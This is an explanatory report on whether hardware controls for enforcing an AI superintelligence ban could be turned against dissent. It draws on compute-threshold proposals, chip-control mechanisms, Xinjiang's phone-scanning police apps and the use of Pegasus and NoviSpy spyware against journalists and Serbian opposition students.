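# Could AI enforcement on personal devices be turned against political dissent?

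## Why might a ban on superintelligence reach personal devices?

Artificial superintelligence means AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Nobody has built it, and some researchers want governments to stop anyone from building it until people know how to control it. Most of their proposals rely on regulating hardware. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a government that knows where the chips are and what they are running can, in principle, enforce a limit on training. Today most of those chips are in large data centres. If an ordinary computer could one day do the same work, a government would need to watch or control ordinary computers to enforce the limit.

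Enforcing the ban through personal devices would require device-control infrastructure, meaning hardware, software or network equipment that lets someone other than the owner observe, restrict or disable a device. Such infrastructure might track where a device is, see what it runs and stores, or limit which programs it will open. A lot of it already exists for ordinary purposes. An employer can wipe a lost work laptop, and a mobile operator can block a stolen phone. Device-level AI enforcement would add controls inside chips, phones or computers to stop prohibited AI training or use.

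The political worry about such controls is capture, in which a government or other body gains control of a system and uses it for its own political ends, whatever the system's original purpose. The incumbent (the party, leader or government currently in office) is the obvious candidate to do this, because it usually appoints the people who run the controls. Capture is narrower than repurposing, which is any use of a system for an end other than the one that justified building it. For example, a phone operator that used its list of stolen phones to chase unpaid bills would be repurposing the list, but it would be capture if a minister used the list to silence an opposition party's phones.

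### What current proposals regulate

One of the more detailed drafts of a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

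The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence and police agencies would track down existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections, and inspectors would then have continuing physical access to them.

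These limits are deliberately low because, according to Scher and colleagues, nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. By the figures they use, the openly downloadable models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would forbid anyone from training such models again. Even so, the rules don't cover phones and home computers. A high-end gaming card has perhaps a sixth of an H100's raw speed, so someone would need about a hundred of them in one place to reach the 16-chip limit.

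### Why the reach could grow

A FLOP threshold is only a proxy for a model's capability, which is what governments care about. As researchers find better training methods, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the same institute, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A government that wants to hold capability constant must therefore keep lowering its training threshold and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. At the lower rate, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to about 5 chips after one year and, after four, to a fifth of an H100, which is roughly one gaming card.

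The same point can be worked from the training threshold. Suppose a consumer graphics card performs 1.65×10^14 FLOP per second and that a training program keeps it busy 40% of the time. In a year of about 3.15×10^7 seconds, it completes

1.65×10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 2×10^21 FLOP,

which is some 480 times less than 10^24. If the computation needed falls by a factor *r* each year, the card catches up after ln(480)/ln(*r*) years. The table gives the result for the draft's two thresholds, and for a run a hundred times larger than its ceiling.

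| Run that the card must match | Shortfall today | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | about 5 times | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 480 times | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 48,000 times | 9.8 | 2.6 |

The table includes the last row because models trained with around 10^24 FLOP already circulate freely and have not proved catastrophic. If danger begins well above that level, the relevant date is years later at the slow rate, but only about one year later at the fast rate.

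The calculation leaves out a lot, most importantly memory. Training software has to store a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) along with several further sets of numbers used to adjust them. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, while a good gaming card holds a few tens of gigabytes. An owner could move data to and from slower storage, but the card would then spend most of its time waiting, and 40% utilisation would be unrealistic. The calculation also assumes that methods developed on huge clusters bring the same savings on one small card, which they may not. Other assumptions may make the dates too late, since the calculation holds the card's speed fixed and gives the owner only one card. The dates are therefore better read as a sign that the gap could close within a decade than as a forecast of when it will.

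Barnett's paper also describes ways a ban could reach small devices even if no single card were powerful enough on its own. Developers might learn to split one training run across many small clusters, each within the legal limit. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit again, or having internet service providers look for the traffic patterns of a distributed run. That last option would mean monitoring the network that carries everyone's traffic. Someone might also train a dangerous model and leak it. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few, so containing a leaked model would require controlling far more hardware than preventing its training would.

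Neither paper recommends policing home computers. Barnett thinks that governing AI through computation will probably stop working once one consumer card suffices. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they call the idea "certainly not morally desirable". They propose restricting AI research instead, so that training methods stop improving and the thresholds remain useful. But if training methods improved despite these restrictions, a government that had banned superintelligence to prevent human extinction could well try policing ordinary computers before giving up.

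### A less alarming estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different proposal in July 2026. Its "Plan A" would have the United States and China jointly slow AI development, with registration and inspection for chip factories, large buyers and data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay defending the plan, estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take about 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together, which no one could assemble in secret. The essay adds that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale and used specialised AI chips rather than consumer devices.

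Plan A's figure is consistent with the calculation above, in which a single card reaches its target in a few years, because the two measure different things. Plan A's figure is for a frontier model, which takes far more than 10^24 FLOP, and it assumes today's training methods and devices. The single-card calculation starts from a lower target and assumes that training methods improve every year. The physical limits also differ. Linked phones have plenty of memory between them but lose most of their useful power to latency, the delay in passing results from one device to another. A single card avoids that delay but runs out of memory.

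Plan A's figure is therefore good evidence that nobody needs to control personal devices now. It is much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because a tenfold or hundredfold gain in efficiency would shrink the required share of the world's devices by roughly the same factor. The plan aims to slow such gains, but it also requires companies to publish the research behind their models, which would make any gains that did occur available to everyone.

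The plan also has a fallback for consumer hardware, triggered by growth in the number of devices. If production were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments might introduce cap-and-trade, which would limit total output and let manufacturers buy and sell permits. Or they might have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. They could also do both, capping ordinary chips but not the redesigned ones. Astral Codex Ten expects the trigger to be met in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom. People dispute whether any of this amounts to surveillance. A chip that must check with an authority before running something gives that authority new power over the device's owner, while a chip that is simply bad at training AI does not.

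### Four ways to control a chip

**Location verification** checks where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within about 150 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without moving the key.

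**Licensed off-switches** stop a chip that lacks a valid, renewable authorisation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes such mechanisms, describes a version that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposed in January 2024. Each licence would permit a set amount of processing before the user had to renew it. The chip would track its own usage and would not need a constant connection. The licence issuer could therefore shut down a chip by not renewing its licence.

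**Remote attestation** lets a device prove to a distant party what hardware it has or what software it is running. As the device starts, a protected part of the chip computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software that loads, then signs the list with a key installed by the manufacturer. The distant party compares the fingerprints with those it expects. Scher and colleagues consider the technology immature for AI chips and point out that owners of chips in unknown places could decline to install the firmware (the low-level software built into a device) that attestation needs.

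**Signed-code allow-lists** block any program that is not on an approved list. Each approved program carries a signature that matches a public key on the device, and the device refuses to run programs without a matching signature. Games consoles already work broadly like this. In an AI ban, the list might name the models that a chip may run. Barnett mentions this approach for a world where dangerous models already exist.

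Location verification and attestation provide information about a device, while licences and allow-lists can restrict or disable it. What a government could do to its opponents with each mechanism depends on who holds the keys and how many devices are covered.

### Where the law stands

American law has so far regulated the trade in chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, rules the Trump administration issued in January 2026 require AI chipmakers to identify their customers and send chips to an outside laboratory for performance checks. The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring checks on a chip's location after sale. The Act is meant to catch smuggling to China, not to ban superintelligence, but it would be an early legal mandate for one of the mechanisms above.

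Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and a committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' legislative tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version for the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism". The term covers location checks by timed signal, on-site audits and signed assurances from trusted American companies. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that any one of these would satisfy the committee's version. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

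The text does not cover personal devices. It excludes ordinary central processors and products that their makers do not design or market for data centres, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce must keep revising its list of covered products so that only data-centre hardware stays on it, so an extension to laptops would need a new law. The text offers weaker protection against kill switches, because the section does not direct Commerce to require one but would still allow one under some other authority.

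The chip industry's trade body called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In an interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia, a member of that body, had privately told him it could do the tracking but never put this in writing.

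*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a scandal then gave momentum to a push in both parties to put chip controls into the defence bill. The scandal concerned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. After a Senate hearing with Huang on 3 December 2026, the reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Nvidia had already announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must install software that can report the chips' location for American government audits.

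## What did compulsory phone software do in Xinjiang?

No country yet enforces an AI ban on personal devices, so the best evidence of how a government might use such controls comes from software that police have already forced onto phones. The best-documented case is in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. In 2017 the authorities in its capital, Urumqi, began ordering residents to install an app that searched their phones for forbidden files and reported any matches to the police.

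The order came during the "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism", which the government launched in May 2014 after a series of deadly attacks. From late 2016 the campaign grew into mass detention. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 Human Rights Watch report, cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps. The government has described the camps as vocational training centres.

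### An earlier attempt on personal computers

Chinese officials had tried something similar with computers in 2009. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told manufacturers to supply a program called Green Dam Youth Escort with every new personal computer sold in China from 1 July. The ministry said the program would protect children from pornography. Researchers at the University of Michigan analyzed it that June and found that it also blocked political and religious phrases, including many about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. They also found flaws that would let any website the user visited take over the computer.

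Computer makers, the American government and many Chinese internet users objected. The ministry postponed the requirement the day before it was due to start. In August the minister dropped it for home computers, but schools and internet cafés still had to use the program.

Green Dam depended on manufacturers, who could object in public, and it would have reached computer buyers nationwide at once. The Urumqi police didn't need a manufacturer's help because they gave their order to the residents of one city, whom they could stop in the street. That may be why the order stayed in force.

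### How JingWang Weishi worked

In July 2017, officials in Urumqi's Tianshan district issued a notice telling Android users to download an app called JingWang Weishi (roughly "Net Guard"), according to NTD, citing Radio Free Asia. The official description, which BetaNews quotes, presented the app as security software that would block pornography, scams and viruses and filter the web for children.

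The Open Technology Fund, which the US government funds, had researchers analyse the version of the app in circulation in autumn 2017. When the owner opened the app, it collected the phone's number, model and unique identifiers. It then compared every picture, audio, video and text file in the phone's shared storage with a list of forbidden files. It sent a server the phone's identifiers and the name, size and fingerprint of any matching file, and prompted the owner to delete the file.

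The app made these comparisons by matching hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files' contents. JingWang used a formula called MD5, which turns a file of any length into 32 characters. For example, a text file containing only "hello" has an MD5 hash that begins 5d41402a. If someone capitalizes the first letter, the hash begins 8b1a9953. If the police put the first hash on their list, the app would find every copy of the "hello" file on every phone it scanned, whatever the file was named, but it would miss "Hello". It would also miss a forbidden video that someone had trimmed by one second.

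The hashes could not practically be turned back into videos or documents, so an owner who extracted the list from the app would see only thousands of rows of meaningless characters. The owner could check whether a particular file was on the list only if they already had a copy of it. The police could change what the app searched for without changing the app itself, because it fetched new hashes from the server. Software that searched phones for banned AI models could work the same way, and owners would not be able to tell whether the list contained only AI models.

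JingWang was also badly insecure. It sent its reports without encryption, so anyone on the same network could read them. The Open Technology Fund's researchers pointed out that an attacker could also insert a false record into a report to frame the phone's owner. The app didn't check that its updates were genuine, so an attacker could replace it with a malicious version.

The researchers found no obvious hidden backdoor. The version they studied ran only while open on the screen and told the user it was scanning. Human Rights Watch (2023) describes the searches as surreptitious, which the code supports for the contents of the list but not for the scan itself. The researchers worried more about later versions, because the app already had permission to read everything in shared storage and an update could have used that permission for much more.

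### The files the police were looking for

The files behind the hashes became known only through a leak. In 2019 someone gave the news organisation The Intercept a 52-gigabyte database from a police surveillance system in Urumqi. Human Rights Watch later found in it a master list of about 50,000 files that the police considered "violent and terrorist", with file names and police labels beside the hashes. The database also held what appear to be JingWang's search results for nine months of 2017 and 2018. Human Rights Watch identified them by their format, which exactly matched the output described by the Open Technology Fund's researchers.

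The results record nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones, or about one search per phone each month for nine months, in a city of 3.5 million people. The app found forbidden files on about 1,400 phones, roughly one in 860. These phones contained just over 1,000 different files from the list, and Human Rights Watch sorted those files by name and police label.

| Type of material | Share of the matched files | Share of the matched phones |
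|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence, such as urging "jihad" | 4% | 4% |
| Overtly political | Not given | 6% |
| Unidentified | 28% | 48% |

The phone column adds up to more than 100% because one phone can hold several kinds of file. Ordinary religious material made up 57% of the forbidden files found, but most of the people found with forbidden files had not stored any of it, and far more had violent clips. A few devout owners could account for a large part of the 57%, because the matched files included readings of all 114 chapters of the Quran.

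Having a violent clip is also weak evidence, since the category included footage of beheadings by Mexican drug cartels, which has no obvious connection to separatism in Xinjiang. The true shares could be quite different because Human Rights Watch could not identify the files on nearly half of the phones.

The master list was broader than what the app found. It included *The Gate of Heavenly Peace*, a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, broadcasts by Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, and two episodes of a popular Chinese travel show that mentioned the war in Syria. The documentary is the most relevant item to political dissent because its inclusion shows that the police were by then treating a film about a pro-democracy movement as terrorist material. Phone owners could not learn this from the app.

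The list was also growing. In July 2019 the *New York Times* extracted 73,314 hashes from another Xinjiang police app. Human Rights Watch compared the two lists and found that the newer one included all but 29 of the files on the earlier one, and that the police had added over 21,000 others in about a year.

The app may have done more than its match rate of one phone in 860 suggests. The rate could be low because few people had such files, because exact matching missed altered copies, or because people had already cleaned their phones out of fear. The search results can't distinguish between these explanations, but interviews suggest that fear played some part. A man who left Urumqi in 2017, whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet, said that people were frightened because they didn't know which apps or files were illegal.

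### Copying travellers' phones at the border

The *New York Times* took its hashes from the app known as BXAQ or Fengcai. Police apparently installed it on foreigners' phones at a border crossing, according to an Open Technology Fund memo reproduced by the Berlin security company Cure53.

BXAQ collected much more data than JingWang. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “BXAQ”* (2019) reports that the app took the phone's contacts, calendar entries, call records and all text messages, as well as a hash of every installed app. It also searched the files of popular Chinese services, such as the messaging app QQ, for account names. It compared the files on the memory card with its own list of hashes, then bundled the collected data into an unprotected file and sent it to an address on a local network.

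Cure53 graded its findings by how certain they were. It regarded the data collection and the unprotected transfer as proven, since both are plain in the code. It only inferred that an officer at the border took the unlocked phone, installed the app, connected the phone to a police Wi-Fi network, uploaded the data and then removed the app. BXAQ's design fits this account well. The app had one screen with buttons for scanning, uploading and uninstalling, and after removal it left only a small encrypted file with the date of the last scan.

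### From flag to detention

JingWang and BXAQ collected data from phones. One of the main systems police used to turn data into decisions about people was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a regional database that combined information from checkpoints, cameras, petrol stations, electricity meters and officials' visits to people's homes. Officials used an IJOP app on their own phones to send in reports and receive instructions. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53 to help reverse engineer it.

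The app listed 36 "person types" for officials to give special attention. Some were connected to violence, such as the families of people who had blown themselves up. Others included people who had stopped using smartphones, people who didn't socialise with their neighbours, and people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". According to the South China Morning Post, a match with any type alerted the authorities.

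The platform flagged other lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, staying abroad too long or buying petrol for a car registered to someone else. It also flagged people whose relatives had recently got a new phone number. Officials had to record whether a person used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp, Telegram and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide what a user does online. Most of the flagged behaviour had nothing to do with religion or ethnicity, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the system collected data on everyone in the region.

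Much of this seems to have run on simple rules. If someone bought petrol for a car registered to another person, for instance, the platform sent a nearby official an "investigative mission". The official questioned the person or their relatives, sometimes searched a phone, and chose an explanation from a menu. They then recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. The platform also produced lists of people for officials to consider detaining. At checkpoints it could send officers instructions to collect information from someone, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

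The platform therefore left officials room for judgement, but the app recorded their location when they submitted information and scored them on how well they completed their tasks. During the campaign, the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal. An official who cleared too many people had reason to worry, so this human check probably did little to protect anyone.

The code is weaker evidence for the later steps. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) made 24 findings but marked only three as proven: that the app recorded blood type and political views, that it received data on people's electricity use, and that officers could report suspicious tools. It graded the tracking of VPNs and encrypted messaging one step lower, as "evident". It graded the messages ordering investigations and arrests lower still, as "assumed", because the code did not show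 how the police used them. Human Rights Watch never logged in to the platform and could not see how the central system chose its targets.

Human Rights Watch (2020) found evidence linking the flags to the camps in a leaked list of over 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang. The platform had apparently flagged these people, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps. About a tenth were detained because they or a relative had downloaded or shared forbidden material.

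Former residents said that ordinary phone use could lead to detention. One woman said her husband had WhatsApp on a phone he had bought abroad. The police asked for the receipt, and soon after she sent it, they took him to a camp. Another woman said the authorities had detained her mother and brother because her mother had called her using a SIM card registered in her brother's name. Police files examined by The Intercept (2021) describe an order to investigate a group on the messaging app WeChat whose members included many relatives of prisoners. The only person police detained as a result had no criminal record and had never heard of the group.

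Nobody has yet shown that a match in JingWang automatically created a mission in the IJOP. Human Rights Watch established in 2023 that both phone apps fed a different police system, called iTap, but says it remains unclear exactly how Xinjiang's many systems relate to one another.

### Why people kept the app

JingWang was an ordinary Android app. The Open Technology Fund's researchers found that it asked for permissions in the usual way and that a user could close it instead of accepting an update. Nothing in their analysis suggests that it could stop an owner from removing it. The police kept it on people's phones by carrying out random checks in the street. BetaNews and Bitdefender, a security company, report that people without the app faced up to ten days in detention.

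Police could inspect phones often because Xinjiang had a dense network of checkpoints. Nurmuhemmet said that officers stopped his car, plugged his phone into a device for five minutes and handed it back. Some checkpoints also had "data doors", which collected identifiers from people's phones without their knowledge as they walked through. A man who had just left a detention centre set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, and police told him to avoid public places.

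Residents could not avoid suspicion by leaving their phones at home. The IJOP prompted officials to investigate phones that had gone "off-grid", and people who gave up smartphones were one of its 36 types of people. A resident could therefore attract suspicion by having the wrong software, lacking the required software or having no phone. Closing off these ways around the software took a large police force. A control inside a chip could achieve some of the same effect without street checks, since the owner could not simply delete it.

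### Counter-terrorism and the recorded use

The Chinese government says that Xinjiang faced separatism, terrorism and extremism, and that aggressive surveillance was necessary to defeat them. In a March 2019 white paper, it claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. Officials have said that their systems target terrorists "with precision".

The terrorist threat was real. A bomb attack on an Urumqi market killed dozens of people in 2014, the militant Turkistan Islamic Party claimed responsibility for attacks in Urumqi and Beijing, and some Uyghurs joined armed groups in Syria. The file list included Islamic State videos and calls for violence. But a system that flags people for using the back door or buying petrol for a friend cannot be very precise, and Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information against genuine terrorism was not one of the system's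 central goals.

One reason is that Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that ordinary religious practice can qualify, so officials could expand the list without admitting to a change of purpose. The limits that the law did set made little difference. Only criminal investigators may search a phone, and they must present a warrant, but former residents described searches without one. No Chinese law makes it a crime for an individual to use WhatsApp or a VPN.

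It is also unclear whether this counts as capture, because the government that misused the system had designed it and had no independent courts or free press to overcome. An Australian Strategic Policy Institute study, summarised in Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang*, even places the IJOP under a Communist Party commission, whereas Human Rights Watch says that the police run it. Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence of what compulsory phone software can do for a government that faces no opposition, but much weaker evidence of how often a government with courts and elections would misuse such software in the same way.

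### Phone searches in the rest of China

No one has shown that police elsewhere in China have relied on a compulsory file scanner like JingWang. But Human Rights Watch notes that the authorities increasingly require people to install apps for fighting fraud, controlling Covid and spreading party ideology, and that many of these apps collect large amounts of personal data.

The Ministry of Public Security launched its National Anti-Fraud Center app in 2021 to warn people about scam calls and websites. That September, the *Financial Times* reported that police were using it to identify and question people who had visited foreign financial news sites. The report relied on interviews with people the police had contacted, not on an analysis of the app's code. If their accounts are accurate, this is a clearer example of repurposing than anything in Xinjiang, because most people would accept an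 app meant to prevent fraud, but police used this one to find people who read foreign financial news.

Police also searched phones to find out who had taken part in the "white paper" protests of late 2022, in which people held up blank sheets to oppose Covid restrictions and one-party rule. Human Rights Watch believes that officers did this by hand, one phone at a time.

Officers have faster methods. In 2019 people began finding an app called MFSocket on their phones after police checks. Meiya Pico, a Chinese company that sells forensic equipment to the police, made the app. In July 2025 the American security company Lookout described MFSocket's apparent successor, Massistant, which works with a program on a police computer. Massistant collects location data, text messages, photographs and contacts, and can take data from the encrypted messaging app Signal. An officer must have the phone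 in hand to install it. It can't search 1.2 million phones every month, as JingWang did, but an officer who has already picked out a protester can use it to copy their messages and contacts.

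## Whom do governments watch once they own spyware?

Police in Xinjiang could order a whole city to install their software. A government that faces elections and independent courts would find that much harder, but it can buy commercial spyware that secretly takes over individual phones. The best-known products are Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group; Predator, from a network of companies called Intellexa; and Graphite, from Paragon Solutions, also founded in Israel. Investigators keep finding these tools on the phones of journalists, activists and opposition politicians, including some in democracies, although the sellers say the tools are for catching terrorists and serious criminals.

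### From purchase to infection

NSO says it sells only to government agencies, and it needs an export licence from Israel's defence ministry. The licence determines which governments may buy Pegasus, but the customer decides whose phones to attack. Sellers rely on this division when people accuse them of enabling abuse. A lawyer for Tal Dilian, the former Israeli military officer who founded Intellexa, said that sellers must take responsibility before a sale, but that "governments bear full responsibility for their use after purchase", according to a Committee to Protect Journalists article that allAfrica carried in February 2026.

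Customers need little technical skill to use spyware. When WhatsApp sued NSO for attacking its users, WhatsApp cited testimony in its court filings that a customer only had to enter the target's phone number and the system did the rest.

Some attacks infect a phone only if the target taps a link, which the attacker sends in a message with a plausible story. A zero-click attack requires no action from the target because it exploits a flaw in software that handles incoming messages automatically. The target sees nothing unusual and has no chance to take precautions.

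Once Pegasus is on a phone, the attacker can do anything the owner can, as Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) explains. Citizen Lab is a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates spyware. The attacker can read notes, pictures and messages, and secretly turn on the microphone and camera. Encrypted messaging apps offer no protection, because the spyware reads messages on the phone after the app has decrypted them. The spyware also exposes everyone who has written to the owner.

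### What the seller can see and refuse

A seller can refuse to sell to a government, or cut it off afterwards. NSO has said that it would end a commercial relationship over serious wrongdoing. But in 2021 the company said that it did not operate the systems it sold and could not see the data its customers collected. If so, it would depend on customers or outsiders to tell it about abuse.

In December 2025 journalists published the "Intellexa Leaks", a collection of the company's internal material. According to an article in allAfrica, the material suggests that Intellexa's staff could get into parts of customers' Predator systems and view data taken from targets' phones. Amnesty International's technical staff, who analysed the material, relied partly on a training video in which an employee appeared to connect remotely to customers' live systems. The video can't show how often staff looked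 at such data or whether customers had agreed to it.

If the leaks are accurate, a seller with this access could notice a journalist among the targets and object, and would find it harder to claim ignorance of abuse. But the access would also let a foreign company's employees read the private messages of a country's politicians and criminal suspects.

The spyware maker Paragon presented itself as an ethical seller from the start, according to *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). In 2019 it hired WestExec Advisors, a Washington consulting firm, to help write its ethical commitments. Paragon stopped dealing with its Italian customers only after news broke in early 2025 that someone had used its spyware against journalists and activists in Italy.

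### The 2021 list of 50,000 phone numbers

The Pegasus Project, which 17 news organisations published in July 2021, gives the widest view of whom governments choose to watch. Forbidden Stories, a non-profit in Paris, led the work with technical help from Amnesty International. They started with a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's customers had selected since 2016 because the owners were of interest to them.

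Reporters identified the people behind just over 1,000 of the numbers. The *Washington Post*, one of the partners, counted more than 600 politicians and officials, 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists and at least 65 business executives among them.

A number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone. Amnesty examined 67 phones from the list and found signs of infection on 23 and of an attempted attack on another 14. Its tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. NSO denied that this was a list of Pegasus targets and said that the numbers could have come from a lookup service with many other uses. However, some of the phones showed traces of an attack that began soon after the time recorded beside the number on the list, occasionally within seconds. This is good evidence that NSO's customers attacked some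 of the people listed.

Amnesty found traces of attacks on 37 of the 67 phones it examined, or 55%, but somebody already suspected an attack on those phones, so the result isn't evidence that governments attacked half the numbers on the list. The 1,000 names are also a poor guide to the rest of the list, because they make up about 2% of it and a reporter can identify a cabinet minister's number much more easily than a drug trafficker's. Many of the other 49,000 numbers could belong to criminal suspects.

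The Mexican entries are the most relevant to opposition politics. About 15,000 of the numbers were Mexican, and at least 50 of those belonged to people close to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, including his wife and children. Someone added them in 2016 and 2017, when he was the main challenger to the governing party. He won the presidency in 2018. The list can't show whether anyone hacked his family's phones, and investigators have forensically examined few of them. The evidence from Serbia is firmer because researchers there could examine the phones.

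### Serbia's students and the 2026 elections

Aleksandar Vučić and his Serbian Progressive Party governed Serbia from 2012. In November 2024 the canopy of a newly renovated railway station in Novi Sad collapsed and killed 16 people. Students blamed corruption, and their protests grew into the strongest challenge the party had faced.

A month later Amnesty International published an analysis of phones belonging to Serbian journalists and activists. Researchers from the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, took part. As SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) recounts, police had taken the phones while interviewing their owners. Someone then used a forensic product from Cellebrite to get into the phones and install previously unknown spyware, which the researchers named NoviSpy. It sent what it collected to an internet address belonging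 to the Security Information Agency (BIA), Serbia's domestic intelligence service.

Norway had donated the Cellebrite product to Serbia's interior ministry. Police in many countries use such products to copy data from seized phones, so this was an accepted tool put to another use. In February 2025 Cellebrite said it would stop certain Serbian customers from using its products, according to Kosmo's *Nach der Serbien-Wahl* (2026).

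That same month, two journalists at the investigative news site BIRN received suspicious messages from a Serbian number. The messages linked to a web address that Amnesty connected to Pegasus with high confidence. According to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025), this was the third time in two years that the organization had found Pegasus used against Serbian civil society.

The largest known wave of spyware targeting came to light in August 2026, when Apple warned people in 110 countries that someone had probably targeted them. Twelve Serbians who had received warnings contacted the SHARE Foundation. Citizen Lab examined the phone of one, a member of the student movement, and found that a zero-click attack had infected it with Pegasus around the turn of the year. Citizen Lab believes Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025, so the student's phone may have been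 out of date.

The SHARE Foundation also found a new version of NoviSpy on two other phones. One belonged to a student whose phone the authorities had taken while police questioned him. Private messages from the other had been disclosed live on Informer, a television channel that favours the ruling party. That brought the total to 14 people, including an opposition member of parliament and a local councillor.

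The most prominent case is that of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026), published on 19 October, six days before a parliamentary election, found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus to hack his phone that year. Đokić had supported the protests and resisted government pressure to end the students' blockades. KSAT's *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026) reports that police raided his offices in March, citing an investigation into a student's death. Until September, people had spoken of him as a possible leader of the students' election list.

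Citizen Lab also noted that Apple had sent Rade Bajić a warning. As a prosecutor, Bajić had worked on alleged corruption in a property project linked to the American president's son-in-law. The evidence about the 16 people known by then varies widely in strength.

| Evidence | People | Who they include |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus infection found on the phone | 2 | A student and the rector |
| NoviSpy infection found on the phone | 2 | A student whose phone the authorities had taken |
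| Apple warning, infection not established | 12 | A member of parliament and the prosecutor |

The SHARE Foundation pointed out that the first 14 cases coincided with local elections on 29 March. Its adviser Andrijana Ristić suggested that the ruling party had used those elections to test the spyware before the national vote. Ristić was guessing about motive, and the only Pegasus infection with a published date came two to four months before the local elections. The choice of targets is better evidence of a political purpose than the timing.

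Nobody has proved which agency used Pegasus in Serbia. NSO sells only to states, and the SHARE Foundation says the control system is typically on the customer agency's own premises. Few foreign governments would have a reason to watch Serbian students and a local councillor. About 20 minutes before Reuters reported the attack on Đokić, a pro-government tabloid published what it said was audio of him discussing his political ambitions, according to The Times of Israel's *Serbian opposition figure targeted with Israeli-made spyware, research group says*. The tabloid did not say where it got the recording.

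This evidence is all circumstantial. Digi24's *Scandal de spionaj în Serbia*, citing the *Guardian*, says there is no evidence that Vučić's government was behind the Pegasus attack on the student. Ana Brnabić, the speaker of parliament and a senior figure in the ruling party, denied that anyone had spied on students.

The evidence of official involvement is stronger for NoviSpy, because it was linked to a BIA internet address in 2024 and infections followed police questioning. Starks (2026) reports in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that the SHARE Foundation and Amnesty both think the police or the secret service installed the new version. They have not established which one did.

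### After Vučić's defeat

The students' list won the election on 25 October with 53.01% of the vote against 38.98% for Vučić's, according to the full count in Origo's *Hivatalos* (2026). Spyware therefore did not keep the incumbent in office, whoever was using it. The spying may still have done damage, since nobody knows how the students would have organised or voted without it.

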